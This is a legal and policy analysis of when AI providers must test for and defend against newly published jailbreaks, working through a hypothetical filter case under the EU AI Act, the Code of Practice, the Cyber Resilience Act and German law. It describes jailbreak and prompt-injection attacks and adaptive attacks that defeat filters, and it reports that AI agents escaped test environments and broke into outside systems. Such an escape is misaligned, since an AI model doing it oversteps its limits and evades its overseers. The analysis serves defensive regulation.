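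A high-risk system can also count as satisfying Article 15's cybersecurity requirements without relying on prEN 18282, if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

### When a defence becomes obsolete before it is proved

The demand for proof comes from fields where the causes of failure do not adapt to the defence. Wind does not adapt to a bridge's design, so twenty years of standing is evidence that the bridge will keep standing. A jailbreak filter that has worked for three months may have done so only because no skilled attacker has tried to beat it. Time in service is therefore weaker evidence for a filter than for a bridge, and waiting for more of it has a drawback.

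In the example case, outsiders confirm on day 60 that the filter works, and the adaptive attack that beats it appears on day 75. If the law required 90 days of successful use, the filter could not qualify until day 104, 29 days after that attack. A strict rule might then exclude the filter altogether, and its successor could be excluded in the same way. If this kept happening, providers would never have to adopt a new defence, while attackers kept using the old attack.

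Supporters of this view can reply that the filter's failure on day 75 confirms their suspicions. They are partly right, but a weakened filter can still be useful. On the invented figures from the cost-benefit test, the filter is worth its cost even against the adaptive attack, provided attackers do not keep trying. Whether a defence is legally obsolete should therefore depend on how much protection it still gives and what it costs.

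A better reply is to let a defence be proved by tests in which skilled attackers who know how it works try to defeat it. The outsiders who replicated provider A's result on day 60 may not have tried to defeat the filter. If skilled attackers had spent those weeks on it, they might have found the weakness, and experts could have graded the filter more accurately. Such tests can provide useful evidence within weeks, whereas a record of trouble-free use takes months or years to build. They also suit the AI Act's wording, since experts can generally acknowledge a tested defence before every company uses it.

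Assessing general methods instead of individual filters would also reduce the problem. It may remain good practice to monitor accounts for repeated attempts, limit what a model can access, and keep filters easy to replace, even when each filter lasts only a few weeks. But a court could not conclude that a provider was adequately protected just because it had a filter, so the current filter would still need testing.

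### What provider B had to do by day 120

Article 15 would not apply to provider B if it sold only an ordinary general-purpose chatbot. Suppose instead that it sells the hospital system described above and that the high-risk duties already apply. If "generally acknowledged" means established good practice, the filter does not qualify before day 400, and provider B did not have to install it by day 120. If recognition by outside experts and a successful trial are enough, the filter qualifies on day 60. Provider B then had 60 days to adapt it and check which medical questions it blocked. That seems enough for most software but could be tight for a product that needs extensive retesting.

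Neither date excuses provider B for changing nothing. The attack was a known risk soon after day 0, and Article 9 required a new assessment. Provider B could have used established measures, such as limiting access to patient records, and waited for better evidence about the filter if that assessment had shown that those measures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Provider A's position on day 80 is stronger. It had no proven defence against a five-day-old adaptive attack, so its compliance would depend on its other safeguards and on whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

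An older harmonised standard could change the result for provider B. If one was in force on day 0 and required no such filter, provider B might be presumed compliant until a revised standard replaced it. In the example, the new requirement arrives 780 days after the injury. The presumption would help much less if the older standard already required new tests whenever a relevant attack appeared, because provider B ran none.

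## The view that a public authority should declare the baseline: the EU Code of Practice for advanced models

So far, the date on which provider A's filter enters the legal baseline has ranged from day 14 to day 400, depending on who judges it and under which law. A provider has to guess which date a court will choose, and the court often decides years later. A public authority could remove the guesswork by examining each new defence and announcing when providers have to match it. The same date would then apply to every provider, and nobody would have to reconstruct what experts believed in a particular month.

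The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closest to having a public authority declare the baseline. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces them, can question providers and test their models. But neither the AI Act nor the code of practice that accompanies it settles who determines the state of the art.

### Article 55 and the risks it covers

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. As reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, it requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The next point requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not mention the state of the art, so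 it sets no technical level for repairing the weaknesses that testers find.

A new class of attack first affects the search for weaknesses. Testing tools hardly reflect the state of the art if they leave out a published attack that works on several companies' models. The standardised protocols mentioned in the Act can fix how testers choose their requests and count successes while leaving the list of attacks open. A provider would therefore have a weak argument if it left out an attack published last week on the grounds that nobody can have standardised it yet.

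The article covers only systemic risks. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the most capable models, be able to spread widely, and be capable of significantly affecting the EU market through the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The code lists four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. Providers must also look for others, such as risks to privacy or public mental health.

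One customer's leaked record is not a systemic risk, but the same class of attack may also extract help with a biological weapon. The provider therefore has to find out what else the attack makes possible. If this includes harm on the scale of a biological weapon, Article 55 requires the provider to address the weakness, even if the only harm so far is the leaked record.

### How a new attack enters the required tests

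*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes one way to meet these duties. It sets out ten commitments, each with more detailed measures. Its glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers of such models accept among themselves as the best available. This is close to the industry custom that Judge Hand refused to treat as decisive in the tugboat case. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, so a provider can do what all its competitors do and still fall short of the state of the art.

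Three of the measures on systemic risk analysis expressly require "at least" the state of the art: Measure 3.2 for model evaluations, Measure 3.3 for risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm), and Measure 3.4 for estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Before any of this, Measure 3.1 requires the provider to gather outside information, through methods such as literature reviews and web searches, and to use it in designing the model evaluations.

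In the example case, provider B should find the paper soon after day 0 and try the attack on its own model. If the attack works, provider B should add this new way for an ordinary user to get a dangerous answer to its risk model. Its old risk estimate is then probably far too low, because it was based on the assumption that the safeguards would stop most attempts.

The first test need not be extensive. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that the code requires more extensive evaluations depending on the results of lighter ones. Provider B could begin with an automated test of the published attack, using a small set of forbidden requests, and investigate further only if the model answered any of them.

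### When the provider must strengthen its defences

The duty to defend has a looser standard. Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations, which must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and names jailbreaking as an example of that pressure. It lists possible mitigations, such as filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, but makes none of them compulsory.

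Whether a defence is sufficient depends on the remaining risk. Under Measure 4.1, providers set criteria in advance for deciding which systemic risks are acceptable, and apply them with a safety margin that allows for people getting around the safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue to offer the model only while the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must improve the safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, as necessary, and then assess the risks again.

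An attack that succeeds 80% of the time may add little risk if the model can provide nothing more dangerous than what is in a library. If the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the same attack could make the risk unacceptable on the day it is published. The provider would then have to restrict the model before anyone had built a filter. In that case the code produces nearly the same result as the strictest reading of product liability, but because of the size of the danger rather than the publication itself.

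In a recital, one of the introductory statements used to interpret the code, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. This is weaker than a direct obligation, and a provider that keeps its old safeguards could rely on the word "often". But it could hardly claim to have conclusively ruled out a risk when a published attack gets through them four times in five. The glossary also defines "appropriate" broadly, to include best practice, the state of the art and anything more innovative, provided the measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose.

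Measure 5.1 also requires providers to consider how they release a model. A company that plans to publish the weights can't rely on filters or recall every copy when a new attack appears, so it has to judge before release whether the model would still be acceptable if its safeguards were defeated.

### How soon the provider must reassess

The code has separate rules for updating two kinds of document that each signatory keeps. The Framework is a general plan for managing systemic risks, and a Model Report explains to the AI Office why a particular model's risks are acceptable.

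Measure 1.3 requires the provider to assess its Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework. One example is that safeguards "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". A published attack with an 80% success rate is such a ground once the provider has confirmed that it works on its model, and arguably even before, since a likely loss of effectiveness is enough. After the assessment, the provider must make any necessary update without undue delay, and it must keep the Framework at least state-of-the-art.

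Measure 7.6 requires a new Model Report when the justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. The earlier report must already list the foreseeable conditions that would defeat that justification, and a new class of jailbreak would be an obvious entry. Incidents involving a similar model are also triggers, so a successful attack on a competitor's model can count. Developments that suggest the earlier tests were misleading are triggers too. The provider must also redo the full risk assessment, not just correct the report.

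A provider must update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds for doing so. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. That outer limit is for routine changes and doesn't entitle a provider to ignore a serious attack for six months. The provider must give the AI Office access to each update within five business days of approving it.

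A stricter rule applies when a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that itself triggers an update. The provider must then finish the assessment before releasing the change. The better reading is that a purely protective filter does not trigger this rule, because it does not undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A broader reading could delay an urgent filter until the assessment is finished.

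These provisions make the date of awareness important, and a signatory will find it hard to plead ignorance. Measure 3.5 requires monitoring after release, through means such as public forums and rewards for people who report flaws. It also requires providers to give independent evaluators access, and a provider may hold back the evaluators' findings only for a limited time.

### The proposal by Eder and colleagues

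In an April 2026 memo, written after an expert workshop in October 2025, Eder and 16 colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, The Future Society and elsewhere propose a way to establish what counts as the state of the art. Their main argument, based on the glossary, is that if best practice is what providers accept, and the state of the art goes beyond best practice, then acceptance by providers cannot be the test for the state of the art. They conclude that a wider group, including academics, civil society and independent experts, must make the judgement.

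This reading fits the text and has a practical advantage. If only the providers' own practice counted, they could keep the standard low by all doing little. But the glossary does not mention outside experts, and a provider could argue that "forefront" means the most advanced method in use anywhere, whoever has checked it. Provider A's filter could then be state of the art on day 14.

Eder and colleagues treat the state of the art as the outcome of a process. Anyone can propose an advance, including a university or a single researcher, as long as the evidence is sound. That evidence can come from peer review, independent reproduction or a structured survey of expert opinion. For jailbreaks, reproduction will usually matter most because it can be done in weeks, while peer review often takes months.

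In their summary of the memo, Eder and colleagues propose three criteria, which they base on precedents in EU law:

- Availability means that providers can actually adopt the measure and that it is more than an aspiration. Its inventor need not publish everything if full disclosure would create a security risk or make the measure less effective.
- Proportionality means that the measure offers the best possible relation between effectiveness and burden. If the risk is uncertain or especially high, the precautionary principle justifies more demanding measures at greater cost.
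- Verifiability means that outsiders can examine the claims made for the measure. This requires documented methods and, for experiments, results that others can reproduce.

The process has three steps. First, experts and authorities monitor where existing measures no longer suffice, for instance because a new risk has emerged. Anyone may then develop a solution and submit evidence for it to the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office decides whether the measure meets the criteria, consulting the Scientific Panel of independent experts where needed, and tells providers of the new state of the art.

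To make this work, the memo recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on how to judge a measure's effectiveness, set up secure channels for evidence, give the Scientific Panel a formal role in disputed cases, and regularly consult existing expert networks. The office should also keep a register of state-of-the-art measures. A taskforce of the code's signatories can already pass such information to providers, but a register would also benefit researchers and the public. Only people with permission would see sensitive details.

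Guidance from the AI Office could take effect quickly. Under one of its recitals, the code must be interpreted in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the AI Act, so new guidance can change what signatories have to do without another round of drafting. Warnings about attacks could take effect even faster, because signatories looking for systemic risks must take account of relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends them or publishes. Signatories would have to respond to a short notice about a new attack class long before anyone had agreed on the right defence.

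### Applying the three criteria to the filter

The criteria give different dates for the attack and for the filter. The code explicitly requires state-of-the-art testing, and a published attack is a testing tool.

| Criterion | The attack, used as a test | Provider A's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Met on day 0, if the paper contains enough detail to repeat the attack | Met on day 14 for provider A, and for others once they know enough to build a similar filter |
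| Proportionality | Met, since a first test costs little | Met against the original attack, less certain after day 75 |
| Verifiability | Met as soon as outsiders can repeat the result | Met on day 60 |

A provider might therefore have to test for the attack within days or weeks of publication, while the filter qualifies on day 60 at the earliest. Under the memo's process, providers would then wait for the AI Office to assess the filter and announce the result. If the official guidance on day 400 was that announcement, the assessment took 340 days.

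Provider A controls part of the timing. If it keeps the filter's design secret, outsiders may be able to test the filter without learning how to build one, which would make it verifiable but not available to competitors. Partial disclosure, for instance only to the AI Office and other providers, would help, but a company that has spent money on a good defence may not want to give its rivals the design.

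Proportionality is the hardest of the three to apply. A measure offers the best relation between effectiveness and burden if no alternative gives at least as much protection for less. But, as in the earlier cost calculation, the value of one defence can depend on another. Take the same 200 attackers a day, let each make up to ten independent attempts, and assume that they use the original attack where there is no filter and the adaptive attack where there is one:

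| Defence | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|
| None | practically all 200 |
| Filter only | about 194 |
| Monitoring that stops each attacker after two attempts | 192 |
| Filter and monitoring together | 102 |

An assessor who examined each defence separately could reject both as nearly useless, although together they stop almost half the attackers. (The figures assume that monitoring catches every attempt and that attackers cannot open new accounts.) A register would therefore have to list combinations of defences as well as single products.

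The precautionary principle can also change the result. Against persistent attackers using the adaptive attack, the filter alone saved about $5,600 a day at a cost of $30,000. If the true chance of an injury were ten times higher, it would save about $56,000 and be worth its cost. For rare disasters, nobody can estimate the probability to within a factor of ten. A regulator that waited for a reliable estimate would in effect reject the filter, but the memo's version of proportionality allows the regulator to decide in favor of the filter without one.

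None of the criteria expressly requires skilled attackers to have tried to defeat the measure. The memo recommends guidance on effectiveness, which could fill this gap if it allowed only results from adaptive testing as evidence. Without such a rule, the AI Office could announce a defence as the baseline just as attackers defeat it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The obligations in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it can request documents, get access to models for evaluation, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm Sorainen reports that the Commission adopted detailed rules of procedure on 20 July, including rules on how it gets access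 to a model for its own tests.

The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. A bank that cannot get its supplier to deal with a known jailbreak could use the last channel.

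Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients. Most probably had to answer questions about copyright only, since Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives the same figure for the copyright requests and reports that only some developers of the most advanced models received the safety questions. According to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, the safety questions concerned protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and how companies monitor the use of their models after release. Monitoring is the most relevant of these topics to jailbreaks. Virkkunen did not mention how providers determine the state of the art or how fast they respond to published attacks.

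The Commission has since focused on a different kind of failure. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

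*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies by early December. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. A provider could not use that argument if a known jailbreak worked on its public chatbot.

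These cases may still indirectly affect how the law treats jailbreaks. If the Commission decides that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, it will have to explain what an adequate one would have included, and that explanation could be the first official statement of what "state of the art" means in Article 55.

### Providers that set their own limits

Critics of the code can point out that providers still choose much of what the AI Office will measure. Each company defines its own levels of risk, decides which are acceptable, and interprets "sufficiently robust". According to Uuk, several organisations and researchers object in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

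The code's risk levels have a weakness when applied to jailbreaks. Providers must define the levels by the model's capabilities and may add other factors. A jailbreak gives more people access to capabilities the model already had, so a provider that looked only at capabilities could conclude that a new attack had changed nothing. The code does not support that conclusion, because it also requires providers to plan the safeguards needed at each level and allow a margin for their failure. But it sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

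Self-chosen limits can also penalise the more careful company. Suppose provider A promises that no known attack will succeed in more than 10% of attempts, while provider B sets its limit at 50%. If both use the same filter on day 75, the adaptive attack succeeds in 30% of attempts against each. Provider A must then act because it has exceeded its limit, while provider B doesn't have to.

The code partly protects against this. A provider must justify its limits, and the AI Office normally receives the full Model Report, including random samples from the tests. Provider B would have to explain why an attack that works half the time leaves a serious risk acceptable, and the AI Office can reject that explanation after doing its own tests on the model. But these checks work only if someone carries them out, whereas a common minimum published in advance would limit how lenient a provider's promises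 could be. This is a good argument for the register the memo proposes.

### Whether the AI Office has enough staff

Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have a technical background, and they must supervise the world's largest AI companies, read their reports, investigate incidents and evaluate models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which considers the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

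The AI Office can get outside help with the technical work. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as Lead Scientific Adviser. Under the memo's process, universities and companies would supply most of the evidence. This help reduces the problem, but somebody would still have to examine conflicting claims and defend the result against companies with large legal departments.

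A slowly updated register would do more damage than no register if providers treated an entry as proof of compliance. Suppose the AI Office lists the filter on day 70 and has no time to look at it again. From day 75, provider B could install a filter with a known weakness and cite the register in its defence. Each entry should therefore state which attacks the measure has withstood and when, and should lapse unless renewed. The AI Office could also publish a warning about the new attack first and revise the entry later, since a warning takes less work than assessing a replacement.

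### A voluntary code with the effect of law

Signing the code is voluntary and, according to Zacherl (2025) in *Code of Practice*, is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. But the AI Office uses the code to assess signatories and, Mätzler reports, expects other providers to comply with the code's chapters in another way. If that is accurate, all providers are measured against the chapters, although no parliament voted on them.

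A possible reply draws on the Kalkar decision, which accepted an open reference to technology because parliament had taken the essential decisions itself. The EU legislature likewise enacted Article 55, which refers to the state of the art, and provided for codes of practice in Article 56. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the code went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from providers, civil society and independent experts. The EU's Court of Justice can review fines.

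This reply is strongest for model evaluation, where the Act refers to the state of the art. It is less convincing for risk modelling and risk estimation, where the code requires the state of the art but the Act requires only that providers assess and mitigate the risks. A company that signed the code has little ground to object to a requirement it accepted, but one that did not sign could reasonably argue that the legislature chose a more flexible duty outside model evaluation.

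The same objection applies more strongly to the register. If the AI Office could raise the baseline by adding an entry, it would in practice be making binding rules, and some of their details would be confidential. People must be able to find out what the law requires of them, so a provider should not be fined for lacking a measure it was not allowed to read about. The AI Office could avoid this by treating an entry as strong evidence of the state of the art and letting a provider rebut it by showing that another defence protects at least as well. One of the code's recitals already provides a basis for this by recognising alternative methods that achieve equal or better results more efficiently.

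### Provider B's position as a signatory

Suppose provider B has signed the code, its model carries systemic risk, and the attack extracts dangerous help from the model as well as customer data. If the baseline rises only when an authority announces it, provider B had no duty to install this filter before day 400. The code still required it to test the model soon after day 0, to reassess its safeguards once the attack worked, and to restrict the model or improve its defences if the risk was no longer acceptable. By day 120 it had done none of this, and four months without a test is too long under any sensible reading of "a reasonable amount of time", vague as that phrase is.

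If the injury is serious, provider B must normally send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. In a later report, it must analyse the causes, including any circumvention of safeguards, and it would have to mention a paper that had been public since day 0. The code also requires provider B to keep records of its key decisions, so the AI Office could ask why provider B chose to leave its defences unchanged.

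Provider A also has to reassess, because the adaptive attack makes its filter materially less effective on day 75, even though no better filter exists. Five days is short for a full assessment, so an unfinished report on day 80 would probably not be a breach. But if the first tests showed an unacceptable risk, provider A would have to restrict the model without waiting for a new filter.

The AI Office could fine provider B, but the injured person would receive none of the money. A breach of Article 55 might still help that person in court, since the new product liability directive treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. The person would have to show that Article 55 is such a safety requirement and that it protects individuals as well as society. Provider B might also have satisfied the AI Office with a filter that blocked only requests about weapons and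 cyberattacks, even if that filter let through the jailbreak that caused the injury.

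## The view that providers owe a timely response: vulnerability handling and disclosure

Under every view so far, provider B's weakest point is that it did nothing for 120 days. The views disagree about which defence it should have had and from when, and a defence can lose much of its value while people argue about it. Lawmakers could avoid much of that argument by regulating the provider's response instead of prescribing a filter or any other defence. A provider would have to notice a new attack, find out whether it works on its own model, judge how dangerous it is and decide what to do, all within a set time.

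A duty to respond in a timely way can begin on day 0, because any provider could have read the paper and tried the attack that day, even though nobody had a filter yet. The duty is also easier to enforce, since dated records are enough to show whether a provider tested its model, while a judge needs experts to decide whether a filter was state of the art on day 60. It also does not go out of date when attackers change their methods. Software manufacturers are already coming under rules of this kind.

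### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, when manufacturers will have to "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in relation to the risks posed to their products, and test those products regularly. They must also provide a contact address for reports of flaws and publish information about flaws they have fixed. These duties normally last at least five years.

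The Act sets no fixed number of days for repairing a flaw. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026 allows manufacturers to weigh the danger of a flaw against a genuine reason for a short delay, such as a slightly later release that would also fix other flaws. Cost, commercial strategy and appetite for risk do not justify inaction on their own. The guidance is therefore stricter about cost than the GDPR, which lists cost among the factors to consider.

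Testing must also keep up with new attacks. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the guidance requires manufacturers to check whether new threats call for new tests, not just repeat the same tests at intervals. A provider that only reruns last year's jailbreaks would fail this requirement even if its model passed every time.

The Act also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that this requirement applies. A flaw is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions, and a flaw that lets an attack succeed in 80% of attempts seems to qualify. From December 2027, a provider will need a strong justification for launching a new app while such an attack still works on it.

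### The reporting deadlines and what triggers them

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and cover products already in circulation. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers report through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team, and ENISA normally receives the report at the same time.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
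|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other mitigation is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Publishing a jailbreak does not by itself trigger any of these deadlines. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Recital 68, reprinted in the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), adds that vulnerabilities found in good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about an exploited vulnerability and how they can protect themselves.

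The reporting deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the problem, whatever the source of the information. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* gives customer complaints and media reports as examples. Orrick notes that the guidance ties "becoming aware" to the interpretation used for personal data breaches. Under that interpretation, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and it may first investigate briefly. A rumour on a forum would not be enough, but a provider could not postpone the deadline by leaving a credible complaint unread.

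These deadlines are for informing authorities, not for repairing the product. If no fix or mitigation ever becomes available, the 14 days for the final report never begin. The authorities may therefore receive only two early notifications about a jailbreak that nobody can yet stop, unless they ask for an interim report.

### Whether a jailbreak of a hosted model falls within the Act

Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted model depends on how the user reaches it. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the Act covers an app installed on a phone but not software reached only through a web browser, unless that software supports the functionality of a covered product. The Act also covers remote processing that the manufacturer designed and that the product needs to work. A chatbot app is of little use without its model, so the app brings the hosted model within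 the Act.

| How people use the model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| In a browser only | Normally outside |
| Through the provider's own installed app | App and hosted model both covered |
| Inside another company's installed product | That product is covered, but the provider's cloud service probably is not |
| As downloaded weights | Uncertain, and normally outside if the weights are free and the company does not make money from them |

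The third row follows from the preamble, which excludes cloud services developed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer. A bank that builds a hosted model into its app is still responsible for the app. CMS's *AI in every product* warns that weaknesses involving commercial models typically arise in the integration, for instance when a model reads a manipulated email and treats its content as an instruction. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The last row is uncertain because the Act defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are numbers that code uses.

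Even when the product is covered, a jailbreak may not be a reportable event. The Act's definition of a vulnerability covers most jailbreaks because it includes any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But reporting also requires that someone acted without the system owner's permission. A customer who jailbreaks a hosted model uses the provider's system in a forbidden way, which arguably meets this requirement. A person who jailbreaks a model on their own computer owns the system and needs no one's permission, so that jailbreak may not be reportable. The Commission may clarify how the Act interacts with the AI Act in later guidance.

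### The German duty to monitor products after sale

German tort law imposes a similar duty without listing deadlines. According to Schwenzer's *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, lawyers have recognised a separate duty to monitor products since the Bundesgerichtshof's *Benomyl* judgment of 1981 at the latest. The manufacturer must find out about harm caused by using its product and continually follow scientific and technical developments in the field.

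The facts resemble the jailbreak problem more closely than those of most product cases. Apple growers used the fungicide benomyl against scab, and some of the fungus had become resistant to it, although the product had not changed. The court accepted that a manufacturer can be liable for a harmless but ineffective product if users rely on it and therefore do not use an effective one. A company that sells a jailbreak filter would be in much the same position if it learned that attackers had adapted to the filter but did not tell its customers.

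A manufacturer that discovers a danger through monitoring may have to change its production, warn users or, in serious cases, recall the product. The Bundesgerichtshof limited the duty to recall in December 2008, in a case about nursing beds with defects that endangered patients' lives. A care insurance fund wanted the manufacturer to pay for refitting the beds. The court rejected the claim because in these circumstances the manufacturer only had to warn. The DGUV (2009), the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that such funds already had a legal duty to supply patients with safe beds, and that the manufacturer could expect them to fulfil it.

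A provider could make the same argument about a hospital or bank that uses its model, since those customers have their own security duties. The argument works if the customer can act on the warning, for example by disconnecting the model from its records, but not if only the provider can repair the model. The court also left room for stronger duties where people would knowingly ignore a warning and endanger others, as an attacker would. For a hosted model, the equivalent of a recall is to suspend a function or return to an earlier version. This costs far less than collecting thousands of beds, so a court would have less reason to require only a warning.

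### A response procedure for jailbreaks

These duties can be turned into a procedure that an authority could check. The following time limits are invented to show how it would work, and no law sets them.

| Step | What the provider does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads new research and reports sent to a public address, and logs the date | Day 2 |
| Reproduction | Tries the attack, including reworded versions, on every model it offers | Day 5 |
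| Severity rating | Judges the possible harm, the attack's reliability and the skill it takes | Day 7 |
| Interim restriction | For a serious attack, disables a function, limits access or watches accounts more closely | One day after the rating |
| Fix | Chooses a lasting measure or records why it is waiting | Provider sets a date and reviews it monthly |
| Retest | Has skilled testers try to beat the fix | Before closing the case |
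| Record | Keeps the results, the reasons and the name of the person responsible | Throughout |

The severity rating matters most because a provider may receive hundreds of reports, many of them variants of one attack. Grouping them by attack class avoids repeated work. Freshfields reports that ENISA recommends established tools for deciding which software flaws to fix first, such as the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. That system scores flaws listed in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and most jailbreaks are not listed there. Providers would therefore have to build their own scale, based on the data and tools the model can reach in each product.

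ENISA's playbook lets manufacturers fix a flaw, mitigate it, accept it for a defined period or defer it with written reasons. Each decision needs a responsible person and a review date. The review date is particularly useful for jailbreaks, because a provider may reasonably accept a weak attack and find a month later that someone has made it reliable.

The interim restriction allows the deadlines to be short. Building a good filter in a week may be impossible. Turning off the model's access to email for a week is crude, but it is quick and reversible.

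### When the clock should start

A time limit needs a starting point, and the three obvious choices give very different results in the example case. The second row assumes that the researchers warned providers privately six weeks before publishing.

| Starting point | Provider B's clock starts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Day 0 | Providers benefit if research stays unpublished |
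| Private notice | Day −42 | Some researchers publish without giving notice |
| First known misuse | Day 120 at the earliest | Someone has already been hurt, and providers benefit from not looking |

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty begins when misuse is known, which makes sense for warning authorities about attacks in progress. A duty to protect people should begin earlier. Starting it only at known misuse would also reward providers for weak account monitoring, since a company that does not look for misuse will seldom become aware of any.

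Private notice is a better starting point for the response period than publication, provided that the period starts when a report with enough detail to repeat the attack reaches the provider's public contact address. If it started only when an employee had read and understood the report, providers could gain time by handling reports slowly. For attacks published without notice, the period has to start at publication, perhaps with a few extra days for the provider to find the paper. The fairest rule would start the period at notice or publication, whichever comes first.

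### Coordinated disclosure and the 30-day limit

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells the provider about a flaw and allows a set time for a fix before publishing. The provider gets a head start on attackers, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to use that time. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have a coordinated disclosure policy.

Coordinating disclosure is harder for jailbreaks than for ordinary software flaws. One attack class may work on several companies' models, so the researcher has to warn all of them and agree with them on one disclosure date. If one company patches early, observant users may work out what it fixed. Notifying the developer also does little to fix weights that people have already downloaded.

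Measure 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, as Zacherl reproduces it, limits how long a provider can keep outside evaluators' findings secret. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, another model. The provider's disclosure procedure cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after the provider learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only where exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk.

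The exception is sensible, but it covers the most important cases. For example, publishing a jailbreak that extracts help with a pathogen could increase the risk, and the provider is the first to judge whether it does. The most dangerous weaknesses could therefore stay both secret and unfixed. It would be safer to require the AI Office's approval for any extension and to make the provider restrict the affected function in the meantime.

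If the researchers in the example had given six weeks' notice and provider A had still needed 14 days, its filter would have been running four weeks before the paper appeared. Provider B would have had 162 days before the injury instead of 120.

### What liability does to research

If a provider's liability begins when an attack is published, the provider benefits from preventing publication. It can forbid testing in its terms of use, suspend researchers' accounts, threaten to sue, or pay for reports on condition that the finder stays silent. Competitors also benefit under product liability law, because they can keep the development risk defence while the finding stays secret, even though their users remain exposed to the attack.

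A provider could also use publication against its competitors. It could discover an attack, protect its own model in secret and then publish, which would start the competitors' liability on a day of its choosing. Starting the response period at private notice would remove much of the benefit of both tactics. Silencing the researcher would no longer delay the deadline, and requiring notice to every affected provider would take away the advantage of surprise.

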